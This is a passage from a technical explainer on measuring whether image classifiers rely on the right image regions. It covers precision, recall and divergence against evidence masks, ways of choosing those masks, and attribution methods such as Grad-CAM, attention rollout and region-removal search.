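# Precision, recall and divergence as measures of whether an image classifier relies on the right regions

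## What is being compared, and what the three measures say

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "locomotive" or "arctic fox". Developers train it on labelled pictures and judge it by its accuracy, the share of new pictures it labels correctly. Precision, recall and divergence instead concern the regions of a picture that the classifier relied on, and mostly measure how far these match the regions that hold the real evidence for the label. Developers use these measures to catch a classifier that gives the right label for the wrong reason.

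*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The classifier correctly labelled a picture of an electric locomotive, but the pixels that appeared to matter most were on the tracks around the engine. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports a similar association in CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. Railway tracks strongly push CLIP's output towards "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the object in the picture is unrelated.

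Accuracy does not reveal whether a classifier relies on the right regions, because test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures and contain the same coincidences. If nearly every train in the collection is on tracks, a detector of tracks and a detector of trains will have almost the same accuracy. They would give different answers for a picture of empty tracks or of a locomotive in a museum hall, but the test set may contain few of either.

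Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. They cut the object out of ImageNet photographs, filled the hole with plausible scenery, and ran trained classifiers on the results. Six representative models still named the missing object in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong labels came from the 25 classes most similar to the right one. When the object was instead placed on a plain black, white or noisy background, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. Bersch and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the object and, to a lesser extent, on its surroundings. A useful measure therefore has to show how much a model relies on the background.

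### Three objects and one comparison

The comparison involves the trained classifier being examined (the model), an attribution map and an evidence mask. The attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, scores each pixel or patch of an image by its contribution to the model's output. The evidence mask marks the region that counts as correct evidence. It comes from human annotators, from a segmentation model (software that outlines objects), or from the way someone constructed the image.

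Analysts often reduce the map to an attended region by keeping only the pixels above some threshold. Some methods return a region directly, without a map. A localization score is any number that measures how well the map or region spatially agrees with the evidence mask.

The model is used only in the first step, when the attribution method produces the map. The measures then compare that map with another image of the same size, and they could be computed just as easily if the map had come from a different model or a random number generator. Even a procedure that ignored the model and highlighted the middle of every picture would score fairly well on photographs with a centred subject.

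### Precision, recall and two kinds of divergence

Precision is the share of the attended region that lies inside the evidence mask. If the mask in the locomotive picture covers the engine but the attended region covers mostly track, precision is low even though the label is right. A variant called mass precision is the share of the map's total positive score that falls inside the mask, so it needs no threshold.

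Recall is the share of the evidence mask that the attended region covers. Boggust and colleagues describe a correctly labelled image of a dog in which the model relied only on the face. Every attended pixel lies on the dog, so precision is high, but most of the dog lies outside the attended region, so recall is low. In their picture of a cab, the attended region covers both the cab and the street, so recall is high and precision is low. Low recall is not necessarily a fault, because a face is enough to recognise a dog and a mask of the whole animal includes more than is needed.

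"Divergence" has two meanings, and confusing them leads to serious misreadings. *FocaLogic* (Zhao, Chen and Xu, 2026) uses the word for a measure called focus divergence here. Its method looks for minimal sufficient sets. Each is a set of image regions that preserves the model's prediction when the rest of the image is removed, but fails to do so if any one of its regions is also removed. An image can have several such sets, and focus divergence measures how much they differ, weighted by area.

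Suppose a photograph shows two coffee mugs, and either mug alone preserves the label "coffee mug". The two minimal sufficient sets do not overlap, so focus divergence is high even though nothing is wrong with the model. If one of the sets were instead a patch of red tablecloth with the same area as the mug, focus divergence would be the same, because its calculation does not use the evidence mask. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise reading it together with precision and recall.

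Distributional divergence treats the attribution map and the evidence mask as two probability distributions over the image and measures the distance between them. The usual example is Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the dog example, if the map puts its whole score on the face, mass precision is perfect, but the divergence is above zero because the mask spreads its weight evenly over the entire animal. Even the name "Kullback-Leibler divergence" is ambiguous. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) identifies at least two different measures that researchers on human eye movements had published under that name. One compares a map with the density of eye fixations across the image, and the other compares the map's values at fixated points with its values elsewhere.

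None of these measures replaces accuracy. Boggust and colleagues show an image of a truck clearing snow in which the attended region closely matches the mask, yet the model labels it "pickup" instead of "snowplow".

### Two questions with the same arithmetic

Researchers use localization scores to test either whether a model uses the right evidence or whether an attribution method finds the evidence the model uses. The calculation can be identical, but researchers testing the model assume that the attribution method is accurate, while those testing the method assume that the model uses the right evidence.

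Boggust and colleagues study the model and take the attribution method as given. They call the fidelity of such methods a critical area of research, but a separate issue. In their view, a low score on a correctly labelled picture often indicates that the background was important to the model.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which evaluates the method that produces the map. The researcher names an object class present in the picture, produces a map for that class, and finds the map's highest point. The point is a hit if it falls on the object and a miss otherwise, and the method with the most hits ranks highest. The scoring does not take into account whether the model classified the picture correctly or the extent of the object.

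The same work shows how easily the two questions can be confused. For the tag "father", the map concentrated on the child in the picture, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues took this as a discovery about the classifier, which may rely heavily on the presence of a child to identify a father. For "sink", the map peaked on the faucet, and they list this as a typical failure, explaining that faucets and sinks often occur together. Both maps may accurately show what the classifier had learned, but the pointing game would still count the faucet as an error by the attribution method.

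Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, deliberately use one score to assess both attribution methods and models. They tile four photographs into a mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes, and compute the share of the positive attribution for the target class that lands on the two correct tiles. They first rank six attribution methods by this score, then use misplaced attribution to find biases in the models. By their definition, a more accurate model and a better attribution method both push the underlying quantity towards 1, so a difference between two scores can come from either.

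### Three possible causes of a low score

Suppose the locomotive picture yields a precision of 10%. The model may have relied on the tracks, and the attribution method showed this correctly. The model may instead have relied on the engine, and the method highlighted the wrong place. Or the model and the method may both have worked as they should, and the mask leaves out something that counts as fair evidence. Further calculations on the map and the mask cannot distinguish these cases.

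Errors in the method are a practical concern. Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), argues that every method in this family rests on its own assumptions, for instance about what should replace an "absent" feature. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

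A probe can also create the effect it seems to detect. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes a photograph of a garden spider in its web. The model labelled the animal "garden spider" and the background patches "spider web". Placing an artificial cover over the spider changed the background labels to "garden spider", as if the model had been using the web as evidence for the spider. But the cover itself appears to have caused the change. When the experimenters painted the spider out of the picture, the model labelled the patches "spider web", and adding the same cover changed those labels to "garden spider" again.

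The mask can also be the problem. ImageNet has a class for the bearskin, the tall fur cap of ceremonial guards, and *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* suggests that military uniforms trigger it. If the mask covers only the cap, a map that highlights only the uniform has a precision of zero. Whether that is an error depends on whether the task allows the uniform as evidence for the cap. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) object more generally that tests against object outlines assume the classifier decided from the object itself, which nobody can ensure with natural photographs. They mention known failures, such as missing a cow because it stands on a beach and labelling an empty green hillside "herd of sheep".

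High scores need the same caution. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on biased pictures, including coffee mugs shown only against pure red. They report that two common attribution methods, Grad-CAM and LIME, often still highlighted the main object when the model was biased or distracted. Grad-CAM derives its map from a late layer of the network, while LIME fits a simple substitute model to the classifier's responses. If they are right, a flawed model can get a good score because the attribution method does not reveal the flaw.

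Rendered images can remove most of the doubt about whether a mask marks the right pixels. Arras and colleagues rendered scenes of geometric shapes on a uniformly coloured surface and asked a trained network questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The rendering software records which pixels belong to the sphere, and the plain surface carries no information about the answer. Some doubt about the model remains, because the mask marks the pixels the network needed for the answer and the network may have used others.

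### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map or region reflects what changes the model's output, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that the two must be kept separate. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to images. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the medical example of a classifier that should report cancer because of the lesion, not because of an artefact in the image. If the classifier used the artefact, a map that highlights the lesion is plausible but unfaithful, and a doctor who trusts it is worse off than with no map. A map that highlights the artefact is faithful, even though it looks wrong.

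An explanation can also help users without reflecting how a system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to accept, and their performance would improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject human-provided labels in any test of faithfulness because such labels record what people think the model should do. Their objection applies to precision and recall against an annotator's mask when somebody uses them to rate attribution methods. The human standard is legitimate when the question is whether the model uses the right evidence, because the model has to meet that standard. This use still requires separate grounds for treating the attribution map as faithful, which precision cannot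 provide.

Those grounds are never complete. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be strictly faithful and propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that researchers can only assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

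### Origins and order of work

Similar scores were used earlier in research on human vision, where "saliency" meant how strongly a spot in an image attracts the eye. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) analysed eight ways of comparing a predicted map with recorded eye fixations, including Kullback-Leibler divergence. The pointing game, also from 2016, tested maps drawn from classifiers. CLEVR-XAI (2020) used masks known by construction, and Focus (2021) used mosaics. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) explicitly treats the Focus score as precision and adds other classification metrics for methods that also produce negative attributions. In January 2026, FocaLogic combined precision, recall and focus divergence.

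An analyst chooses the evidence mask, extracts the attended region, and computes precision and recall, then divergence. The analyst then compares the results with the chance level, which is the score an uninformative map would get under the same procedure. Next, the analyst uses ablation to check that the model depends on the region at all, replacing parts of the picture and recording how the output changes. The measures can then be considered together to help decide whether to approve, monitor or retrain the classifier.

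## Choosing the ground-truth evidence

An evidence mask marks the parts of an image that the analyst judges to be fair grounds for a label. The same attended region can have a precision of 100% against one mask and close to zero against another. The analyst should therefore choose the mask before looking at any attribution map, because afterwards it is tempting to redraw it until a favoured model scores well.

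### The object and the evidence

Analysts usually treat the labelled object as the evidence, because many datasets already include object outlines. This makes no sense for some labels. For example, one task in Saliency-Bench, a collection of eight datasets that Zhang and colleagues assembled, is to separate natural scenes from urban ones. The evidence for that task includes the ponds, forests and streets that would be background in a picture of a dog.

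Context can also be legitimate evidence when the label names an object. Railway tracks may be acceptable evidence for "locomotive" in software that sorts holiday photographs, but not in a system that warns track workers of an approaching train, because the tracks are there with or without the train.

A mask can also cover too much, as with the dog recognised by its face. For this reason, Arras and colleagues object to any score that rewards a map for covering the object's full surface. The pet dataset in Saliency-Bench has 37 breeds of cat and dog, and its masks outline the whole animal. Zhang and colleagues call these outlines "proxies" for human explanations.

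A bounding box is a rectangle drawn around an object, so it usually includes some background. A round object fills about 79% of the tightest square around it, and a thin diagonal object fills far less of its box. Saliency-Bench uses boxes for prohibited items in security X-rays, where other belongings may lie inside the same rectangle. High precision against a box therefore shows that the attended region is near the object, but showing that it lies on the object requires an outline.

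Some labels do not correspond to any region of the image. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes 108,948 chest X-rays, of which 84,312 are labelled "Normal". No single patch of a healthy chest shows that nothing is wrong, so for more than three quarters of these images, precision and recall cannot measure whether a classifier relies on the right regions.

### Core and spurious attributes

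When an object outline is the ground truth, a misleading cue outside the object counts the same as empty sky. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) distinguish core attributes, which are visual features that are always part of the object's definition, from spurious attributes, which are likely to appear with the object but are not part of it, such as the fingers in pictures of a "band aid".

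Marking such attributes by hand in every image would be very expensive, so Singla and Feizi asked people to judge the internal units of a neural network instead. They used a network trained to withstand small input changes designed to fool it, because the units of such networks often respond to features that people can recognise. For each class, they took the five units that contributed most to the prediction on average. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw the five images that activated a unit most strongly, with the active area highlighted. Five workers judged whether the highlighted feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as core if most chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose one of the other answers.

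The study covered 232 ImageNet classes with five features each, or 1,160 features in total. Workers judged 160 features spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five were spurious. For each feature, Singla and Feizi then took the 65 training images of the class that activated the unit most strongly and used the unit's activation map in each image as the mask. This produced 52,521 images with core masks, spurious masks or both.

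The class "drake", a male duck, shows why it is useful to mask core and spurious regions separately. An ordinary classifier, ResNet-50, labelled 95.4% of the drake images correctly. When Singla and Feizi added mild noise to a spurious region such as the water, accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points. The same noise on a core region such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6 points. With both kinds of mask, an analyst can report how much of an attended region lies on the duck, on the water and on neither, whereas a low precision against the duck's outline would not identify the water as the problem.

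These masks come from another network's activation maps, and Singla and Feizi say that a mask overlaps its attribute but may not cover all of it. Recall against a core mask is therefore hard to interpret, and a region outside the mask may still lie on the object. Finding a large share of the region inside a spurious mask is more informative, because workers looked at what the unit responds to. In a second check, for 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that the maps highlighted the same attribute in the most and least strongly activating images of the set. The list of spurious attributes is incomplete, and Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss cues without a clear location, such as a person's gender or race.

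The definition is also strict. For a space bar, a feature showing the neighbouring keys would be spurious, although a developer might accept it as evidence because a space bar is normally attached to a keyboard. "Spurious" here means "outside the object's definition", and whether the model may use the feature depends on the task.

### One object or all objects

The effect of mask choice alone on a score is easiest to see in rendered scenes, where the outlines are exact. CLEVR-XAI, from 2020, has 10,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 geometric shapes that often partly hide one another. Its 39,761 simple questions each concern one object. For every simple question, Arras and colleagues made one mask covering only that object and another covering every object in the scene. They trained a network that answered 98.2% of these questions correctly, then scored the attribution maps for its correct answers.

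Their main score is mass precision, which they call relevance mass accuracy. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, averaged 0.85 against the single object and 0.96 against all objects. With the same change of ground truth, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one, rose from 0.71 to 0.97, and Grad-CAM rose from 0.09 to 0.32.

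Layer-wise Relevance Propagation is clearly better than Integrated Gradients when the ground truth is the single object, but the two are practically equal when it includes all objects. Integrated Gradients assigned about a quarter of its score to objects that the question did not concern, and that quarter counts as correct under the wider mask. A high score against all objects therefore shows that the map avoids the empty background, but not that it highlights the right object. Grad-CAM's average more than tripled with the wider mask but stayed low, because about two thirds of its score fell on background that carries no information.

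Even exact outlines do not settle which objects are evidence for harder questions, because, as Arras and colleagues state, there is no unique way to define the relevant objects. One example question identifies a small brown sphere and then refers to other objects of the same size. The narrowest mask contains only the sphere. A second mask adds the other small objects, a third adds every shiny object considered in the steps that identify the sphere, and a fourth covers every object in the scene. The average for Integrated Gradients was 0.67, 0.70, 0.87 and 0.97 on these four masks, respectively.

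The figures are now mainly of historical interest for ranking methods. They describe a 12-layer network tested on 128 by 128 pixel images, and Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise its score against the single object. The effect of the mask on the scores does not depend on those details. The masks also leave out shadows, which the network could have used to recognise shapes, so a map that highlights a shadow scores lower even if it accurately shows what the network used.

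Experimenters can reduce this remaining doubt by planting evidence, which means adding a feature to the images and making the label depend on it. Arras and colleagues mention an earlier dataset of artificial flowers whose classes depended on known features, mainly the colour of the petals or the stem. If nothing else in the picture predicts the label, an accurate classifier must have used the planted feature, and a map that misses it is wrong. Such images are therefore suitable for testing attribution methods, but an analyst needs further reasons to extend the results from a classifier trained for the experiment to one trained on ordinary photographs.

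### Masks from a segmentation model

Few projects have the resources to outline objects by hand in thousands of photographs, so some use software. FocaLogic does this in two passes. First, a segmentation model called SAM divides the whole image into regions without using the label. FocaLogic later builds its minimal sufficient sets from these regions. In the second pass, a related system called Grounded-SAM receives the label as text and outlines whatever it matches to that label.

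Zhao and colleagues compare the second outline with the regions from the first pass and keep the regions that match it with an intersection over union of at least 0.7. Intersection over union is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together, so identical regions score 1. The kept regions, rather than the second outline itself, form the evidence mask, so it is made up of the same pieces as the attended region. Without this step, a model that relied on exactly the right object could lose precision because two programs drew the object's edge differently.

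Zhao and colleagues report that most matched cases score above 0.95. They attribute this to the two segmentation models having identical backbones (the main part of a network, which turns the image into features). They conclude that the 0.7 threshold has little effect on the results, which is reasonable for the matched cases. The high agreement also shows that the two passes draw nearly the same borders.

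The agreement does not show that the mask is correct, because two systems with the same backbone are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a photograph labelled "crane" shows the bird in front of a loading crane. If Grounded-SAM outlines the machine, SAM will probably have drawn almost the same border around it, and the match could exceed 0.95 with the wrong object in the mask. The figure also covers only matched cases, so it does not measure how often the labelled object had no match.

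Before using automatic masks, an analyst should have people check a sample from every class for masks that cover the wrong object, miss instances or have poor borders. Comparing the sample with hand-drawn outlines, or with masks from a segmentation model with a different backbone, would provide an independent check, which the 0.95 figure cannot provide.

### Expert annotation and its errors

Medical images need expert annotators, whose errors differ in kind from those of non-experts. The best-known bounding boxes for chest X-rays belong to ChestX-ray14, an enlarged version of ChestX-ray8 with fourteen findings. Wang and colleagues report giving a radiologist an image and the name of a disease, and the radiologist drew a box around that disease only. They mention 1,600 instances on 983 images, but Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, counts 984 boxes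 on 880 images in the released file. The released boxes cover eight of the fourteen findings, and a single radiologist drew each one.

The radiologist knew the finding's name, so the box shows where the finding is, assuming it is present. The names came from software that searched the written reports for diseases. Wang and colleagues tested the software on another collection of reports that people had annotated, and it reached a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.91. That test measured how well the software identifies diseases in reports, not whether the finding is visible in the image.

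Doctors who reviewed the images rated the labels less favorably. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, a radiologist reviewed 200 images from the collection twice and judged 67.5% of the labels correct the first time and 65% the second. Three other physicians, who each reviewed 100 images, judged between 65% and 84% correct. There were few readers and the samples were small. The error rate may also be lower among the images with boxes, since the radiologist drawing each box had to find something to draw around. Still, a box drawn after reading the label cannot independently confirm it.

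Marking only the named disease can also lower precision when diseases occur together. Wang and colleagues note that infiltration often occurs with atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung). If the box marks the infiltration and the classifier relied on the fluid, precision will be low even if the radiologist drew the box perfectly and the fluid is a real abnormality. The analyst therefore has to decide whether one disease may count as evidence for another.

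A single set of boxes also doesn't show how closely a second radiologist would have agreed. CheXlocalize, a set of outlines for ten findings on images from another hospital collection, makes this comparison possible. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) used two independent sets of outlines. According to Qiu, two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the ground-truth set, and three others with 9, 10 and 18 years drew the comparison set. Both groups had the same instructions, and Qiu found no description of any step to reconcile differences.

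The groups mostly agreed on whether a finding was present. Of the 1,331 combinations of image and finding in the ground truth, the second group also marked 1,294. They agreed much less on the size of the finding. Qiu found that the second group's outlines had a median of 68% of the area of the first group's, and were larger in only 14.7% of cases.

A difference of this size affects the measures. Suppose an attended region coincides with the smaller outline, which lies entirely inside the larger one and covers 68% of it. The region's precision is 100% against either outline, but its recall is 100% against the smaller and 68% against the larger. An analyst with only one set of outlines could not tell that a recall of 68% can represent complete agreement with another group of radiologists. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the human comparison set on findings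 that were small or had complex shapes.

### Recorded gaze

Eye-tracking avoids the need to mark regions by hand. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2023), in *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, point out that boxes for chest X-rays are very costly to collect, whereas an eye tracker can record a radiologist's gaze during normal clinical work. But people also look at places where they find nothing.

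Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, used recordings of five radiologists who each read the same 91 chest X-rays and dictated reports. The researchers made a map of each reading by placing a blurred spot wherever the gaze rested, weighting it by the length of the pause and adding the spots together. They then compared each radiologist's map with the average map of the other four.

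The radiologists' correlation was 0.632, but a plain outline of the lungs, with no information about the patient's disease, scored 0.637. Radiologists look at the lungs in every chest X-ray, and this habit accounts for most of the similarity. To correct for it, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues subtracted each map's correlation with the average gaze pattern across all images. The radiologists' score fell to 0.028 and the lung outline's to -0.187. The best Grad-CAM map scored 0.029.

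They conclude from this that attribution maps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's does. The results support this conclusion on this one measure, but the radiologists themselves score barely above zero on it. On a second corrected measure, where random output scores 0.5, the radiologists scored 0.558 and the same Grad-CAM map scored 0.529.

The best map also shows why gaze is a poor mask for a single label. It was an equal mixture of the Grad-CAM maps for all 14 labels, including findings that the classifier predicted were absent. A mixture of the maps for only the findings it predicted were present scored -0.002. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues suggest that this is because radiologists have to look for every abnormality, including those that an image does not contain. The 2023 work links parts of the gaze recordings to the moments when the radiologist dictates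 particular keywords. This ties each map to one finding, but the map still records where the radiologist looked and may include places that contributed nothing to the diagnosis.

### Matching the mask to the claim

When two masks are both defensible, reporting scores against each is better than choosing one. The costs below are relative because they depend on the number of images and who is qualified to annotate them. Every claim in the last column also assumes that the attribution map is faithful and the score is well above chance.

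| Mask type | Cost | Typical error | Claim that a high precision permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | Low for everyday objects, high for medical findings | Includes background; may repeat an error in the label | The attended region is in or near the marked area |
| Object segmentation by people | Moderate to high | Treats the whole object as evidence and all context as irrelevant | The attended region lies on the object |
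| Core and spurious masks | Moderate; people judge features instead of every image | Incomplete coverage; a strict definition of "core" | The attended region lies on a defining feature, or on a known spurious one if the spurious mask is used |
| Expert contours | High | Experts differ in how much they include | The attended region lies where these experts saw the finding |
| Recorded gaze | Low per image once the equipment is in place | Records searching as well as evidence; follows the usual layout of the image | The attended region lies where readers tend to look |
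| Segmentation model | Low | Wrong or missing object; errors shared with related models | The attended region lies on what the software identified as the object |
| Planted evidence | High; needs new images and usually a newly trained classifier | Other cues left in by accident; artificial images | The method finds evidence that this classifier had to use |

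## Extracting the region the model relied on

The analyst can extract an attended region by thresholding an attribution map or by search. A search removes parts of the picture, runs the classifier again and keeps the combinations of parts that still produce the same label. This tests the network itself, but on pictures with parts missing, and it may take thousands of runs. An attribution map usually takes a fraction of a second to compute but relies on an approximation of the network.

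### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their method for convolutional networks. These networks pass a picture through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to whole parts of objects and the grid still preserves their rough position. It has four steps:

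1. Run the picture through the network and take the score y for one class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of y for every cell of every feature map. The gradient is the rate at which y would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all Z cells of each feature map Aₖ. The average is the weight of that feature map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
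4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

Suppose the layer has two feature maps, each a 2×2 grid, and the class is "locomotive". The first map responds to wheels and contains 4 and 0 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row. The second responds to leaves and contains 0 and 3 in the top row and zeros below. If the average gradients are 0.5 for wheels and −1 for leaves, the weighted sum of the maps is 2 and −3 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. Replacing −3 with zero leaves a map that highlights the left half of the picture, most strongly at the top.

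Each feature map gets a single weight for the whole image. The weight describes the effect of a tiny change, which can differ from the effect of removing something. Selvaraju and colleagues call this weight a partial linearization of the layers that follow. The weights match those of the final linear layer in networks that average each feature map and feed the averages directly into that layer, but they are an approximation in other networks.

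To check the approximation, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 pictures and recorded how the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and Grad-CAM's map was 0.254, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the patches. This is weak agreement, though higher than that of three other methods, which scored between 0.168 and 0.220.

Grad-CAM can still reveal a real fault. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%, and the maps highlighted features such as the white coat and stethoscope instead.

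### From a map to a region

An attribution map is computed for one class, which the analyst has to choose. Selvaraju and colleagues show this with a network that answers questions about pictures. For the question "What color is the fire hydrant?", the map for the answer "red" highlights the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlights its cap.

The choice of class matters most when the model is wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The maps for the dog and cat classes still located the animals. They present this as a strength of the method, but an analyst who scored the dog map would find high precision even though the model had misclassified the picture. To learn what led to the output, the analyst should map the predicted class. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana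 and colleagues, 2026) does this in its comparison of 13 attribution methods on eight networks.

The analyst must also decide how to handle negative values. In the locomotive example, taking absolute values instead of replacing negatives with zero would turn −3 into 3, and the leaves, which count against "locomotive", would become the brightest part of the map. Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every map before scoring it. This doesn't affect Grad-CAM, which already removes negative values, but for methods with signed output, such as Integrated Gradients, it makes evidence against the class look like evidence for it.

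Selvaraju and colleagues measured how some of these choices affect localization error, the share of test pictures in which the predicted class or the box drawn from the map was wrong. The error was 59.65% with the standard method, 74.98% when they kept negative totals, and 58.19% when they took the absolute value of the gradients in step 2. They warn that this test does not fully measure whether a map separates one class from another, because most ImageNet pictures contain only one class. In a picture of a dog and a cat, a map built from absolute gradients could highlight both.

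Normalisation puts maps from different methods on a common scale. The usual form, min-max scaling, subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so every map runs from 0 to 1. This can change which pixels pass a threshold. If a map's values range from 0.8 to 1.0, every pixel exceeds a threshold of 15% of the maximum. After min-max scaling, pixels that started below 0.83 fall below that threshold.

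Scaling also hides how strong the evidence was, because a faint map for an absent class ends up as bright as a strong one. In a version of the pointing game, Selvaraju and colleagues treat a low maximum in the map as a sign that the class is not in the picture. An analyst has to record the maximum before scaling to make the same check.

Grad-CAM's map is as coarse as the layer it comes from. It has 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used and 7 by 7 in several newer networks. In a 7 by 7 map, each cell represents 32 by 32 pixels of a picture 224 pixels wide. Software enlarges the map by interpolating between cell centres, which smooths it without adding detail. If only one cell in the middle of a 7 by 7 map is positive, the extracted region is about 2.3 times as large as the cell at a threshold of 15% of the maximum, and about 0.6 times as large at 50%.

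Small or thin evidence can disappear at this resolution. Selvaraju and colleagues show a picture in which Grad-CAM missed thin bicycles, and suggest the coarse grid was the reason. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), an Oregon State University group's review of its own work, describes a more serious case, in which a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays labelled some patients as having COVID-19 because of printed characters in the image. Grad-CAM highlighted only the general chest area, while a method with a finer mask highlighted the characters. Grad-CAM's map might have given this network good precision if it had been compared with a mask of the lungs.

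The threshold then determines the region's size. Selvaraju and colleagues keep pixels above 15% of the map's maximum. In the locomotive example, this keeps both left-hand cells, while a threshold of 60% keeps only the top one. A single bright spot can also remove other parts of the region. If the top cell rose from 2 to 10, the 15% threshold would rise from 0.3 to 1.5, and the bottom cell would drop out even though its value stayed at 1.

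A percentile threshold fixes the size of the region in advance. *SurgXBench* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures from keyhole surgery and kept a set percentage of the pixels in each map, those with the highest values. At 10%, the region covers a tenth of the picture regardless of how the model behaved. Precision then cannot exceed 50% for an instrument that fills 5% of the picture, and recall cannot exceed 25% for one that fills 40%.

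Percentile thresholds also need care with maps that contain many zeros. Cheng and colleagues' formula keeps every pixel at or above the cut-off. If fewer than 10% of the pixels in a Grad-CAM map are positive, the cut-off for the top 10% is zero and the region becomes the whole picture. An analyst can avoid this by excluding zeros.

Some procedures then keep only the largest connected piece of the highlighted region. Selvaraju and colleagues do this to draw one box per class. This works for a picture of one dog, but in a picture of two separate dogs it can discard one and lower recall, even if the map highlighted both.

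### Attention weights in transformers

Transformers, the other main type of image classifier, divide the picture into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. At each layer, attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the others. Many transformers predict the label from an extra class token, so that token's attention weights already seem to show which patches the model relied on.

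Attention maps need separate justification because an attention weight is only one factor in what a token contributes. The layer multiplies each token's weight by its value vector and adds up the products. A patch with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.05, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 4 contributes 0.4. A map of the weights alone would rank the first patch above the second, even though it contributes less.

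Attention rollout, a common way of combining attention weights across layers, has the same limitation. It averages the weights across the heads in each layer, accounts for the residual connection, which carries each token forward unchanged, and multiplies the results from layer to layer. Its formula contains no term for the class, so a picture of a dog and a cat gets the same map for "dog" as for "cat".

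Nishankar and colleagues applied rollout to ViT-B/16, a standard transformer. The highest point of the map fell inside the box around the object in 64% of pictures, compared with 61% for a random point. Of all the methods they tried on that network, rollout produced the maps that changed least when they altered the picture slightly. But the maps were nearly flat, so their stability is not evidence that they are right.

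Cheng and colleagues use a version of rollout that weights the attention by gradients of the model's output, which ties the map to a particular prediction. Analysts can also apply Grad-CAM to a transformer by arranging the patch tokens in a grid. However, ViT-B/16 predicts the label from the class token alone, so the patch tokens at the end of the last block receive no gradient. Nishankar and colleagues therefore take the map from an earlier point in that block.

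Even with a suitable layer, a method that works on one network may fail on another. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM had an average mass precision of 0.58 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. On EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation, it was 0.27, not far above the 0.18 expected from a random map. They attribute the drop to this attention spreading information across the whole picture. The masks alone cannot rule out that EfficientViT-B2 relies more on the background than ResNet-50 does.

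### Removing one region at a time

FocaLogic runs the model on reduced pictures and needs nothing but the predicted labels, so it also works on systems whose internal workings are closed. The search has four steps:

1. Divide the picture into M regions with the segmentation model SAM.
2. Remove each region in turn, which gives M reduced pictures. Run the classifier on all of them and keep those with the same predicted label as the full picture.
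3. From each picture kept, again remove each remaining region in turn, and keep the results that preserve the label.
4. Repeat until no further removal preserves the label.

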